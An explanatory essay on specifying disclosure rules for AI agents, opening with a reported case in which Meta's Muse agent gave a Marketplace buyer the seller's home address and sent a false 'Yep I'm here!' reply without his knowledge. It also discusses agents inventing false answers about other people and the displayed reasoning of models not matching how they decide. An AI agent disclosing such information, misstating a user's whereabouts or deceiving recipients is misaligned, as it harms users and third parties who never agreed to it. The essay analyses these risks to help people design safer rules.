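# How users can specify disclosure rules an agent can follow

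## What a disclosure rule is and when an agent can follow it

A disclosure rule is a user's instruction about which information an AI agent may give to whom, and under what conditions. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a user by calling tools, sending messages or operating websites. To book a table or sell a bicycle, it needs to share some of what it knows about the user, and the recipient (the person, company, tool or other agent that would receive the information) may well ask for more. Earlier software mostly sent fields that a programmer had chosen. An agent built on a language model composes its own messages, so nobody has decided beforehand what each one will contain, and the user's instructions have to set some of the limits that the programmer used to set.

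A sale in Toronto in September 2026 depended on such an instruction. Matt Robb listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and, as an experiment, put Meta's new agent, Muse, in charge of the listing, the Associated Press reported in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026). According to *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026), Muse negotiated with a buyer, accepted an offer, gave out Robb's home address and agreed to a pickup, all without his knowledge. *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times from a screenshot of Muse's own summary. The buyer reached the building around 9:15 pm and messaged several times. At 9:27 Robb's account automatically replied "Yep I'm here!", but Robb was not there. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave him a negative rating.

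In Meta's first public response, David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote that in similar reports Muse had turned out to be following direct instructions and asking properly for permission. Robb answered that Muse had asked him nothing about the sale until the buyer was at the door. Sood (2026) pointed out in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that neither the screenshots nor Singleton's post was enough at that point to establish whether Muse had overstepped a permission.

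EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) gave a fuller account in October. Robb had entered his building's address as the pickup location and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. He expected Muse to ask him again before accepting an offer or arranging a visit. When he went through the activity with Meta, he learned that the permission covered a reply template containing the address. Singleton said that Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls", and Robb said that Meta intends to make the permission prompt clearer. EconoTimes is a minor outlet and takes part of its story from the Guardian, which had reviewed messages from the exchange. But its account fits what Arntz (2026), in *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home*, relayed from Business Insider in September. If it is correct, Robb and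 Meta do not really contradict each other, because Muse kept to the permission on file, which was much wider than the one Robb thought he had given.

Suppose Robb had been able to give this rule instead: "A buyer may have my street address only after I have confirmed the pickup; before that, give the neighbourhood." When the buyer asks where to come, Muse names the neighbourhood and asks Robb about the proposed time. Robb is out that evening, so he picks another day, and the buyer isn't left waiting outside. The rule would not have stopped Muse from accepting the low price, because a price is a commitment and Robb would need a separate instruction for it. The rule would also have failed if Meta's software had kept sending the template unchecked. A disclosure rule has to govern what is in a message and who gets it, whereas "Allow Always" governs the action of sending Marketplace messages.

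### How an agent comes to disclose something

Flemings, Yi and colleagues, in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2026), illustrate the usual sequence with a restaurant booking. The user gives the agent a task, and the restaurant asks for a phone number. Once the system has authenticated the request, the agent retrieves the number from its memory, along with the user's earlier decisions on similar requests. It then allows the disclosure, denies it, or escalates by passing the question to the user.

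The memory in this sequence can hold far more than the task requires. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) advertises that the agent acts on details a person mentioned only once. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor of information science, told Sataua that an agent with access to a credit card takes in the whole transaction history within seconds, and that the user cannot take back what it has already seen. Some of this information is about other people, such as friends, relatives and colleagues.

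A request for information can be a buyer's question, a required field on a web form, or an input to a tool. An agent that enters an address into a tool that quotes delivery prices has disclosed the address to the tool's operator, even though it sent no one a message. To make a reply more helpful, an agent may also volunteer a detail that no one asked for.

The last step is sending the message or making the tool call, and a rule has to take effect before then. For some data, designers can avoid this problem by keeping the data hidden from the agent, which cannot put into a message what it cannot read. Muse uses passwords and payment details that it cannot see, and the payment service Link generates a one-time card for each purchase to hide the real card details. A street address is harder to hide because the buyer who collects a keyboard eventually needs it, but the neighbourhood can be used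 in its place until then.

### Describing a disclosure: contextual integrity

To write a rule about a disclosure one needs a way to describe it, and most recent research on agents and privacy takes its description from contextual integrity. This theory, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed, holds that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its context. The same fact can pass properly from patient to doctor and improperly from doctor to employer. Flemings and colleagues represent each request by five parameters: the data type, the data subject (the person the data belongs to), the sender, the recipient, and the transmission principle, which is the purpose or condition under which the sender passes the data on. The keyboard sale fills them in like this:

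| Parameter | The buyer asks where to come | The buyer asks again after the user has confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Data type | street address | street address |
| Data subject | the user | the user |
| Sender | the agent | the agent |
| Recipient | the buyer | the buyer |
| Transmission principle | to collect the keyboard, pickup unconfirmed | to collect the keyboard, pickup confirmed by the user |
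| Result under the rule | give the neighbourhood | give the street address |

Four of the five parameters are identical in the two columns. A setting based only on data type ("address: yes or no") therefore cannot express the rule, and neither can one based on data type and recipient. Flemings and colleagues' example varies a different parameter. A bank that once received a user's full Social Security number to open an account now asks for only part of it for the same purpose, and the earlier approval plausibly covers the smaller request.

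The data subject needs more care than the table suggests. If the user shares a flat, the address is also the flatmate's, and the flatmate hasn't agreed to its disclosure. The recipient is also uncertain. Flemings and colleagues assume that requests are authenticated or at least not maliciously designed, which is reasonable for a bank but not for a stranger on a marketplace.

Under contextual integrity, whether a flow is appropriate depends on general norms. Researchers who test language models on privacy usually take those norms from statutes or from the pooled judgments of many survey respondents, but one person's preferences may differ from them. Most people find it acceptable to give a restaurant a phone number with a booking, as Flemings and colleagues note, yet a user with a restrictive history might refuse. Similarly, sellers ordinarily tell buyers where to collect the goods. An agent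 that followed only the ordinary practice of second-hand sales might have done what Muse did, and a seller who works from a shop would have welcomed it.

Flemings and colleagues tested models on two public datasets, one about smart-home assistants and one about education. Models that saw a user's earlier decisions predicted that user's judgments significantly better than models that had only general norms. Norms are still useful as a fallback for cases a user has never thought about, but they cannot replace the user's own rule where there is one.

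The same paper says it may be impractical to assume that users can state their preferences explicitly at all. Robb's case gives this some support, since he had a clear expectation that his settings did not express. But he had no trouble stating a usable rule afterwards, when he told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him first. This suggests that the difficulty lay at least partly in what the setup screen prompted him to specify.

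### From the user's wish to the agent's message

A disclosure rule passes through five stages: what the user wants, what the user states, the rule the system stores, the decision on a particular request, and the enforcement of that decision. Each stage after the first can lose something the previous one contained.

Users' preferences about disclosure are often incomplete. A seller who has never dealt with a courier has no view about what to tell one, and will form one only when a courier company asks for the door code.

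Even a user who makes no mistakes can state only the rules that the interface accepts. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), people can restrict a permission in Muse to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time. These limits are useful for controlling when and where the agent acts, but they don't distinguish between kinds of information, so a user who wants the agent to share messages but not the address may have no way to specify that.

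The internal rule is whatever the system keeps and later consults, and the user may never see it. Robb discovered what his permission covered only when he looked through the records with Meta. When software translates a user's ordinary language into a rule, it can lose small but important words. "Only after I have confirmed the pickup" can easily become "only after the pickup is confirmed", which no longer specifies who must confirm. A buyer who writes "great, confirmed for nine!" then satisfies the condition alone.

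An agent that has stored the right rule can still make the wrong decision when it applies the rule to the facts of a conversation. Flemings and colleagues argue that judgments generated directly by language models are unreliable because the models reason poorly about logic and hallucinate in ways that depart from their instructions. They add that the reasoning a model displays often does not reflect the process that produced its answer. Their experiments used models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models probably make fewer errors. Fewer errors would not make the displayed reasoning better evidence of how a model reached its decision.

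Enforcement is the step that stops or releases the message. In Muse, a separate program called Sentinel does this, and Meta says nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. SiliconANGLE reported that Sentinel checks for an existing policy that authorises the outgoing action and asks the user if it finds none. A standing rule, which the user sets in advance for all later requests of a kind, counts as such a policy. Enforcement can therefore work correctly and still apply a rule that nobody wanted. For example, "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages would have let the address through without asking Robb.

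This also explains how Singleton and Robb could disagree about the same records. The finding of "no breach of privacy controls" meant that the message matched the stored permission, but Robb's complaint was that the permission did not match his wish. An investigation that starts from the stored permission will miss any part of the user's wish that was lost before the permission was stored.

### Four tests of a rule an agent can follow

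Each of these losses suggests something to check in a rule before an agent relies on it.

A rule should cover every case it is meant to settle. When an under-specified rule leaves one open, the agent decides by some other means, such as a general norm or a guess. Robb's permission covered replies but did not address visits. The keyboard-sale rule covers any buyer's request for the street address, before or after confirmation, but it does not cover requests for a phone number. A user who cares about phone numbers has to add them to the rule.

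A disclosure rule's terms should be recognisable in the data the agent has. The term "confirmed" is recognisable if the app records the user's approval of a particular pickup, but not if the agent must infer approval from the tone of a chat. Arntz contrasts an audience of "anyone who messages me" with one of "people I approve". Software can look up a list of approved people but not "people who seem trustworthy", although a language model will readily generate an answer about who seems trustworthy.

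The rule should give one answer. Flemings and colleagues quote a typical preference, "I prefer not to share data unless necessary", which two careful readers could apply to the keyboard buyer in opposite ways, because the address is necessary for the pickup but not at the first enquiry. Even the keyboard-sale rule is slightly ambiguous. If the user confirms a pickup with one buyer, the words "a buyer" and "the pickup" do not quite rule out giving the address to a second buyer who is still haggling, though common sense does. Changing "the pickup" to "that buyer's pickup" would close the gap. Two rules that conflict cause the same problem, as when one requires the agent to answer every buyer promptly and another requires it to wait for the user.

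Finally, someone should be able to check whether the agent followed the rule. For the keyboard-sale rule, a log needs to show when the user confirmed and when the agent sent the address. If the agent sent the address before the user confirmed, or without any confirmation, it broke the rule. "Be discreet with my address" can't be checked this way because it doesn't specify an event to look for in the log. Muse keeps an audit trail of what it has done and plans to do, which is the right kind of record for this check. The agent's own explanation of its conduct is a poor substitute because the reasoning it displays can differ from the process that produced its actions.

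A rule can pass all four tests and still be a bad one. "Never give anyone my street address" covers every request, uses a term the agent can recognise, gives one answer and is easy to audit, but it prevents the user from arranging to hand over a keyboard at home. The rule is over-specified, meaning it is so strict that it causes wrong refusals, in which the agent withholds information the user would have shared. Robb suffered the opposite error, a wrong disclosure. "Ask me every time" avoids both errors in theory, but Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action start approving by reflex. Their approval then no longer protects them from wrong disclosures.

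### The forms a rule can take

Users can give an agent a disclosure rule in four main forms. They can set terms, such as using the address only for this sale, and have software compare them with the recipient's promises. They, or a developer on their behalf, can write a formal access rule, which a program evaluates using named fields such as the buyer, the data requested and the pickup status. They can write a privacy statement, a short plain-language description of their sharing preferences that a language model receives as an instruction. Or they can leave the rule unwritten and let the agent use their past decisions to share or withhold information as examples.

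## Deciding what each rule must state

Whatever its form, a rule must state which data it covers, in how much detail, and whose data it is. It must also state who may receive the data, for what purpose, under what condition, for how long, and whether they may pass it on. Contextual integrity groups purpose, condition, duration and onward sharing under the transmission principle. A user does better to write these four separately, because it is easy to think of one and forget the others. The table shows what can go wrong in the keyboard sale when a field is missing.

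| Field | What the rule should state | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data type | the street address | "Keep my details private" leaves the agent to guess whether the neighbourhood counts |
| Level of detail | the neighbourhood first, the full address later | The agent can only send the address or refuse, and a buyer who can't judge the distance gives up |
| Whose data | the user's, and nothing about the flatmate | The agent writes that Sam, the flatmate, is home alone from six |
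| Recipient | the buyer whose pickup the user has confirmed | A second bidder gets the address too |
| Purpose | collecting the keyboard | The buyer asks for the address again to bring the keyboard back for a refund, and the agent gives it |
| Condition | the user has confirmed the pickup | The buyer gets the address at the first enquiry and turns up unannounced |
| Duration | until the buyer collects or someone cancels | The buyer cancels, writes again in three months, and the agent still treats the pickup as confirmed |
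| Onward sharing | the buyer should not pass the address on | The buyer posts it in a group chat, and nobody had asked them not to |

With every field filled in, the rule might read: "You may give a buyer my street address, so that they can collect the keyboard, only after I have confirmed that buyer's pickup. Stop once the buyer has collected it or either of us has cancelled, and ask the buyer not to pass the address on. Before I confirm, give the neighbourhood at most. Don't mention my flatmate." This is three times as long as the original rule, but if the buyer asks for proof of purchase, the agent might still send a receipt with the street address printed on it. The data type therefore has to cover the address wherever it appears, including in documents and photographs.

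The agent is less able to enforce limits on duration and onward sharing than the other fields. It can stop giving out an address, but it cannot make a buyer forget one. It can also ask the buyer not to pass the address on, though it has no way to check. If onward sharing would do real harm, it is safer to send less information.

### Detail and identity

Level of detail is hard to specify because a message can be detailed about both the information it shares and the person it concerns. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varied the two separately in 60 scenarios from PrivacyLens, a dataset of everyday situations in which sharing certain information would break general privacy norms. For each scenario, a language model wrote nine versions of the message, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability, meaning how easily a reader could tell whom the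 message was about. In one scenario, someone tells a mutual friend about the new routine of a woman who survived partner violence. The least revealing version is "A friend of mine is settling into a healthier daily routine." The most revealing version names Emily, says that she jogs in the park each morning, and names the place where she attended a meeting.

The researchers recruited 169 people in the United States, who each judged about ten scenarios and marked each of a scenario's nine versions as acceptable or not. One person's nine answers for a scenario make up a personal privacy boundary, and the study collected 1,650 of these boundaries. In 72% of them, the person accepted some versions and rejected others, so a single yes-or-no setting would have been wrong about at least one version. In the rest, the person rejected every version (13%) or accepted every version (15%).

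Each participant answered as either the sender, the recipient or the person the information was about. Some participants read that the sender's AI agent would write and send the message automatically, and the others read that the sender would do it personally. Neither the role nor the use of an agent significantly changed how much people accepted overall, but both changed what they objected to. When the information was about a third person, identifying details bothered recipients less than they bothered senders, and the people described answered much as senders did. When senders shared something about themselves, added detail bothered recipients less than it bothered senders.

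Identifying details mattered more when an agent sent the message. At the two lower levels of detail, senders sharing their own information were about 24 percentage points less willing to let an agent send a message that identified them. Recipients' acceptance of fully identifying messages fell by 28 to 30 points when the information was the sender's own and by 13 to 15 points when it was someone else's. But recipients became 14 to 16 points more willing to get a detailed message from an agent about an unidentified third person. These figures come from an exploratory analysis, but the tests Guo and colleagues planned in advance also showed the stronger reaction to identifiers.

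For the keyboard sale, this means that "someone will be in from six" and "Sam will be in from six" need different treatment, even though they are equally precise about the time. The first gives the buyer everything the pickup requires. A user who copies their own texting habits into a rule may also end up with one too loose for an agent. Guo and colleagues argue that the user should not be the only authority over another person's information, and that seems right for Sam. The buyer's reaction is a poor guide, since recipients were the most relaxed about seeing other people identified.

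The scenarios were designed to be contentious and nobody sent anything, so the 72% figure should not be applied to ordinary errands. Most sellers would probably agree about giving a confirmed buyer the address, but they may well disagree about what to say before the buyer is confirmed.

### Between telling everything and telling nothing

If a rule can't specify how much detail to share, the user has to share more or less than they want. Lin, Benisch and colleagues (2012), in *A Comparative Study of Location-sharing Privacy Preferences in the U.S. and China*, tracked 59 students in Pittsburgh and Beijing for three weeks and asked them every day about where they had stopped. One question offered a choice between sharing the exact location and sharing nothing. Another let the students choose a level of detail, from the state or province down to the street address.

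When the only options were exact location or nothing, the American students would have shared their location with close friends and family 81% of the time. When they could pick a level of detail, they chose the street address only about 47% of the time, so many of them would have shared more detail than they preferred. The Chinese students mostly would have shared less than they preferred. They refused more often when the choice was exact or nothing, and most of those refusals became some kind of disclosure once a coarser answer was available. A rule that doesn't state the level of detail can therefore make an agent disclose too much for one user and refuse wrongly for another.

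A coarser answer must also be useful to the person who gets it. One student in Beijing called sharing location at neighbourhood level "very vague and not useful at all". That is true for a friend trying to find you in a crowd, but a keyboard buyer can use the neighbourhood to decide whether the trip is worth making.

Giving a broader but true answer is called generalisation. An agent can also leave the fact out (suppression) or replace it with something false but plausible of the same kind (pseudonymisation). Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Say Something Else*, compared the three in 792 scenarios with seven language models. In each trial a simulated recipient wrote to the user, the agent replied, and the recipient asked two natural follow-up questions. Another model then read the conversation and tried to guess the user's private facts. An exact guess counted as 1 and a guess of the right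 category as 0.5, and the average of these is the leakage. A judge model rated how well the replies achieved the user's goal and satisfied the recipient, which gives the usefulness. The overall score for a conversation is

score = (1 − leakage) × usefulness.

| Strategy | Leakage | Usefulness | Score | Rise in exact guesses after follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 6.2 points |
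| Suppression | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 8.3 points |
| Generalisation | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 11.8 points |
| Pseudonymisation | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 3.9 points |

The figures are averages over the seven models. The scores are averaged over individual conversations, so they don't equal the product of the two columns before them. Pseudonymisation has the best score because of its usefulness. Suppression leaked less on all seven models, even after the follow-up questions, so a user who cares far more about a leak than about an awkward conversation should prefer it.

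Generalisation did worst, even worse than no protection. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to how evasive vague replies seem. The judge model rated them the most evasive, evasive replies invite pointed questions, and under questioning the models' answers moved back towards the truth. Generalisation also does little against people who already know the user well, since a partner who has noticed the medical appointments will see through "a health matter".

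This matters for the keyboard rule, because "give the neighbourhood" is a generalisation. The buyer will ask which street, and an agent trying to be helpful may name it, and then mention the bakery next door. The words "at most" in the longer version are meant to prevent this. The rule should also state that the limit applies however often the buyer asks, and that landmarks count as part of the address. The neighbourhood reply may withstand further questions better than the vague replies in the experiment, because the agent can openly say that the address will follow once the seller has confirmed a time. Xiao and colleagues did not test such openness for suppression, where their instructions forbade the agent to hint that it was withholding anything.

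Pseudonymisation doesn't work for the address, because a false one would send the buyer to the wrong house. But the agent could give a false reason for the seller being out on Thursday. Xiao and colleagues call this disclosure management rather than lying, because the user is only controlling facts about themselves and the recipient still learns everything they need to act. They exclude medical, legal and safety-critical settings, where the recipient has a legitimate need for the real value.

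The paper's examples weaken its case for invented answers. Telling a manager "I have a personal appointment" instead of mentioning therapy is a true generalisation, which needs no defence. In the appendix's sample conversation, the agent tells the user's partner that the partner has mixed up two names, and invents a colleague and a minor incident to replace the real ones. The paper's restriction to the user's own attributes should have ruled out such false statements about other people. An agent should use invented answers only if the user has explicitly asked for them.

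### What richer rules gain

Each added field makes a rule longer, so it matters how much the field benefits the user. Kelley, Benisch and colleagues (2010) measured this benefit in *When Are Users Comfortable Sharing Locations with Advertisers?*, using data from 27 people who carried a tracking phone for three weeks. Every day, participants said whether they would have been comfortable letting advertisers know they were at each place where they had spent more than 15 minutes. Their answers covered over 7,500 hours. The researchers then calculated the best possible rules for each person under six kinds of setting, ranging from a single opt-in switch to a combination of place, time of day and weekday or weekend.

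The best rules depend on how bad a mistake is. Suppose someone is happy to share 40 hours of their week but wants to hide 5, and each hour revealed by mistake cancels out 20 revealed correctly. If they can only share everything or nothing, sharing everything is worth 40 − 20 × 5 = −60, so they should share nothing. A rule that shares only office hours might release 30 of the 40 hours without mistakes.

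This is roughly what happened in the data. When an hour shared by mistake counted at least 15 times as much as an hour shared correctly, rules combining place and time allowed nearly three times as much sharing as the switch. Users did not need many of these rules. With mistakes weighted at 100, a single rule of the richest type allowed almost three times as much sharing.

Heavy weights of this kind are plausible. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated a mistaken disclosure to advertisers at 4.74 and a mistaken refusal at 1.67. But missing an advert does almost no harm, whereas a seller whose agent refuses to say where the keyboard is may lose the sale. Of the 24 participants who answered a question about onward sharing, 19 agreed as strongly as possible that online companies should never pass on personal information without the person's authorisation.

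The gains are an upper limit because the calculation started from each person's complete answers, while a real user has to write rules without knowing what they will want later. Kelley and colleagues also measured the burden only by the number of rules, not by how long a rule takes to write or how often people get it wrong.

### Filling in 720 cells

Suppose a user wants to decide every disclosure in advance, and the agent handles 10 data types, 6 kinds of recipient, 4 purposes and 3 levels of detail. The user would have to answer yes or no for 10 × 6 × 4 × 3 = 720 combinations, which takes two hours at ten seconds each. Adding a single condition with two values, such as whether the user has confirmed, doubles the number to 1,440.

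Users can first reduce the number of decisions by picking the finest level of detail they would allow, or none, for each of the 240 combinations of data type, recipient and purpose, rather than judging every level separately. This assumes that anyone who would give the street address would also give the neighbourhood, which is nearly always true.

Grouping saves much more work. The ten data types might form four groups: contact details (name, phone number, email address), home and whereabouts (street address, door code, current location), money (payment details, purchase history) and private life (calendar, health). The recipients could be people the user knows (family, friends), people met through a sale (buyers, couriers) and companies (shops, operators of online tools). The purposes reduce to two: marketing and finishing the task, which covers handover, delivery and payment. The user now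 has 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 decisions to make, which takes about four minutes.

Grouping causes errors when a group contains things the user would treat differently, because no single answer is right for all of them. For example, one of the 24 answers covers sharing home and whereabouts with people met through a sale, to finish the task, and it stands for 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 of the 240 combinations. If the user answers "exact", the courier can find the house, but the agent may also give the buyer the door code. If the user answers "neighbourhood only", the door code is safe, but the courier can't deliver.

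The usual fix is to base the rule for the whole group on its most sensitive member and then add exceptions, such as allowing the agent to give couriers the street address. The remaining mistakes are then mostly wrong refusals, which tend to be less harmful and which the user is more likely to notice.

Defaults can shorten the work further. In *Capturing Social Networking Privacy Preferences*, Ravichandran, Benisch and colleagues (2009) collected location-sharing preferences from 30 phone users over a week and replaced personal details with general labels such as "home" and "work". They then used clustering and decision-tree algorithms to derive a few ready-made policies. Their results suggest that choosing from these policies can reduce the effort of customising detailed settings. A marketplace agent could similarly offer one default for people who sell from home and another for people who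 sell from a shop.

How well a default fits depends on how alike people are. Guo and colleagues found that two people who judged the same scenario in the same role and under the same delegation condition agreed on 59% of the versions on average, compared with 50% expected by chance. People were not very consistent across contexts either, since one person's answers in two different scenarios agreed 64% of the time. Age and attitude to AI did not predict what participants would accept, and a general need for privacy predicted only how strongly they reacted to identifying details. A setup screen that filled in 24 answers based on a single question, such as "how private a person are you?", would get many of them wrong.

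People probably agree more about everyday errands than about scenarios chosen because they break norms. Even so, a default works best as a starting point that the user can see and correct one cell at a time. Someone selling from home could start with "neighbourhood at most, for anyone I don't know" and add the keyboard rule as the only exception.

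## Allowing for the mistakes users make when they set rules

A good default leaves users only a few rules to write, but they still make mistakes in those. Two common mistakes concern what they allow. Over-permission is allowing the release of information the task does not need. Someone selling a keyboard on Marketplace might let the agent give buyers a phone number, although Marketplace messages are enough to arrange a pickup. Under-permission is withholding information the task needs. If the seller lets the agent give a confirmed buyer the street address but not the flat number, the buyer will not know which of the building's forty doorbells to ring.

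The other two faults concern how the user words the rule. The keyboard rule is under-specified because it doesn't cover the case where a confirmed buyer sends a brother instead. An over-specified rule can be too detailed as well as too strict. "Give Daniel the address between six and half past on Thursday" fails when Daniel gets stuck in traffic and asks again at 6:40. "Never write '12 Elm Street' to a buyer" still lets the agent send a map pin.

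Over- and under-permission depend on what the task needs, while wrong disclosures and wrong refusals depend on what the user wants. If a seller lets the agent share their phone number because they like talking to buyers, and the sale doesn't require it, that is over-permission but not a wrong disclosure.

Strict enforcement doesn't repair a faulty rule, as *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes of its own system for checking agents' tool calls against logical rules.

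### Permissions for an imagined assistant

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, measured over- and under-permission directly, mainly to collect data for a model that predicts a user's permissions. They recruited 205 adults in the United States and removed two for invalid answers. According to *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the data, participants imagined training a personal assistant in 2049. In five questions, they picked the tools and data the assistant would need for a request. In another 20, they decided whether the assistant could share particular items with particular tools. They could allow or refuse each item, either permanently ("always share" or "never share") or only once, with the assistant asking again next time.

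In 5 of the 20 permission questions, the assistant asked for some data the task did not need. All 20 included a warning that the agent or its tools might collect incorrect or unnecessary data, and participants had already answered questions about how much privacy mattered to them.

No participant gave appropriate permissions every time. Only 3.0% never over-permitted and 8.9% never under-permitted, while 18.7% chose appropriately for at least 90% of the data types. Nine in ten participants over-permitted on at least 15.4% of requests. The 15.4% is presumably a share of the requests for unneeded data. If it were a share of all requests, at most 10% of participants could have chosen appropriately for 90% of the data types, but 18.7% did.

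The errors depended heavily on the kind of data. For meeting details, 98.4% of permissions were appropriate. Participants over-permitted in 88.9% of cases involving a workspace name, which identifies a company's account on a service such as Slack. Few people would think of that name as private. Participants withheld a child's name 65.1% of the time, work information 57.4% and passport information 54.0%. The under-permission rate for Social Security numbers was 46.3%.

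Wu and colleagues compare willingness to share across domains, but not errors. Participants chose "always share" for 55.6% of entertainment requests and "never share" for 2.9%. For financial requests, the figures were 22.2% and 16.9%. Answers also varied within a domain. Participants chose "always share" for 43.9% of travel requests that involved a calendar, but for 17.8% of those where the assistant fetched documents such as passport scans from a cloud drive. A single rule for all travel requests would have been wrong for many of them.

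The most striking result concerns unneeded data that the agent presented as needed, which participants shared 78.2% of the time. This is a share of decisions, not of people. The study's breakdown sorts decisions by whether the task needed the data and whether the participant thought it did:

| | Participant thought the task needed it | Participant thought the task did not need it |
|---|---|---|
| Task needed it | shared 89% of the time | shared 67% of the time |
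| Task did not need it | shared 78% of the time | shared 38% of the time |

Wu and colleagues infer that many users believe the agent even when it is wrong. But the 78% covers data that participants considered necessary, so we can't tell from it whether they trusted the agent or made the same mistake on their own. Most of these approvals were for one occasion only. Participants gave a standing permission in 30% of the decisions, which is the more worrying error because an agent would keep applying it.

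Some participants became more careful when the agent asked for data it didn't need. On questions with only needed data, 68% of participants chose "never share" at least once, compared with 78.8% on questions that included unneeded data. The percentage who chose "always share" at least once fell from 82.8% to 74.4%, but this is weaker evidence because fewer questions included unneeded data, so participants had fewer chances to choose it.

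It is hard to say whether real users would do better or worse. The warnings and the opening questions about privacy probably made participants more cautious than someone setting up a new app. But they were sharing invented data with an invented assistant, so a careless answer had no consequences for them.

### Who decides what a task needs

All these error rates depend on a list Wu and colleagues drew up of 21 tools, what each one did and what data it needed. They treated those data needs as the correct answer. A language model wrote requests that called for the tools, and three of the researchers removed redundant requests and grouped similar data types.

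Such a list describes one way of building a tool. One delivery service might need a street address to quote a price, while another needs only a postcode. The researchers observe that a placeholder could sometimes replace a child's name, so some participants who withheld the name may have lost nothing.

Users can also withhold necessary data deliberately. Half of the 30 participants who withheld an account password had named finance as a domain that worried them, and the paper describes such refusals as intentional. Someone who won't give an agent a Social Security number and files the tax return by hand has under-permitted, but not by mistake. Participants also split almost evenly over whether to share account credentials or employment details, so no single list could have matched what they all wanted.

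The paper groups similar data types, such as address and location, but the rule for the keyboard sale depends on keeping a street address apart from a neighbourhood. A study that merges address and location can't detect whether a user has chosen the wrong level of detail.

The list works better for over-permission than for under-permission. Sharing data a task doesn't need adds risk and usually brings the user little benefit. But when a user withholds data the task needs, a researcher has to ask why before counting it as an error.

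### Facebook settings in 2010 and 2011

Two older studies avoided this problem by asking Facebook users what they wanted and comparing the answers with their real settings. The figures are out of date because Facebook has since changed its controls, but the settings protected the participants' own photos and posts.

For *A Study of Privacy Settings Errors in an Online Social Network*, Madejski, Johnson and Bellovin recruited 65 Columbia University students in late 2010. Each student filled in a table of 12 kinds of information, such as alcohol, religion and family, and four audiences: friends, friends of friends, members of the same network and strangers. In each of the 48 cells, they marked whether they wanted to show the information, wanted to hide it or didn't mind. The researchers' software sorted the students' posts into the 12 categories by keyword and used four test accounts to check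 what each audience could see. Where the settings didn't match the table, the student looked at the posts and decided whether the mismatch was a real violation.

Every student confirmed at least one violation. Of the 1,191 confirmed violations, 778 exposed something the student wanted to hide, and 413 hid something the student wanted to show. The first kind affected 94% of students and the second 85%. Yet 95% of the students had said beforehand that their settings reflected their attitude to privacy.

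The true number was probably higher, because students confirmed violations by category and audience rather than post by post. But the keyword search was designed to find likely problems, so the study doesn't show what proportion of all posts had the wrong setting.

Liu, Gummadi and colleagues (2011), in *Analyzing Facebook Privacy Settings*, estimated that proportion for photos. In May 2011 they recruited 200 American users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them, for up to ten of their photos, who should ideally be able to see each one. Of 907 photos chosen at random, 37% had the setting the user wanted. Of the rest, 443 were open to more people than the user wanted and 132 to fewer.

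The researchers also examined 768 photos whose owners had changed the setting from the default. Only 39% of these settings matched what the owner wanted. This may be partly because Facebook applied one setting to a whole album, so a user who wanted to share beach photos but not party photos from the same album had no correct setting to choose. The same problem arises when one answer has to cover both a street address and a door code.

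### Why the settings come out wrong

Facebook's default was to show everything to everyone. This explains why errors more often left photos too open than too closed, but it explains the number of errors less well. In the random sample, 46% of the photos were open to everyone, but users wanted this for only 20%. Among the other photos, the errors were almost evenly split, with 147 photos too open and 132 too closed. A stricter default would therefore have prevented the worst exposures, but the settings people had adjusted themselves would still often have been wrong.

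Much of the over-permission in the study by Wu and colleagues seems to come from participants not knowing what a task needs. They shared unneeded data about twice as often when they thought the task needed it. That belief may not be the cause, because the data they mistook for necessary may also have been less sensitive. If it is the cause, an interface should tell users what the task requires, and should get that information from someone other than the recipient. For example, a buyer who asks for a phone number "to arrange the pickup" is a poor judge of whether it is needed. Better information wouldn't eliminate over-permission, since participants still shared 38% of the data they correctly thought unnecessary.

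The evidence for fatigue is thinner. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that how closely they monitor an agent varies with perceived risk, trust, time and fatigue. Fatigue can explain why someone approves the fiftieth request without reading it, but participants in the 2049 study made their errors within about 18 minutes. Reluctance to fix the settings may matter more. When Madejski and colleagues showed students their own violations, the students said they would leave 76% of them alone, including 85% of the cases where the settings hid too much. Some students may have given up on the controls, and others may not have cared much.

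Trust in the agent affects the later step of reviewing what the agent has written. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, gave each of 300 people one of six communication tasks, such as answering their mother's question about work. Each person wrote a reply, read one by an agent and said which they preferred, before anyone had mentioned privacy. They then rated how harmful it would be to disclose each sensitive item in the agent's reply.

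On average, people's own drafts disclosed 15.7% of the items they later rated harmful. The replies they chose disclosed 38.4% of these items, or 55.0% if "both look good" counts as accepting the agent's reply. The same human drafts disclosed 26.5% of the items that were sensitive under the general norms built into the scenarios, so the disclosure rate depends considerably on whether it is measured by personal ratings or general norms.

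Many participants seem to have judged the replies by tone and wording, and only 28.3% both preferred their own draft and gave privacy as a reason. Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked replies that contained all the sensitive items, so the study measures how well people review a leaky message and not how often agents write one. The replies came from models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. Better models will leak less often, but a reviewer reading for tone may still miss the leaks that remain.

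Giving people more control over their information can encourage them to disclose more of it. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) summarises an experiment by Brandimarte and colleagues in which participants revealed more sensitive information when they could decide which of their answers would be published. A user who has written a careful rule may similarly become less cautious about information the rule doesn't cover.

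### What people say and what they do

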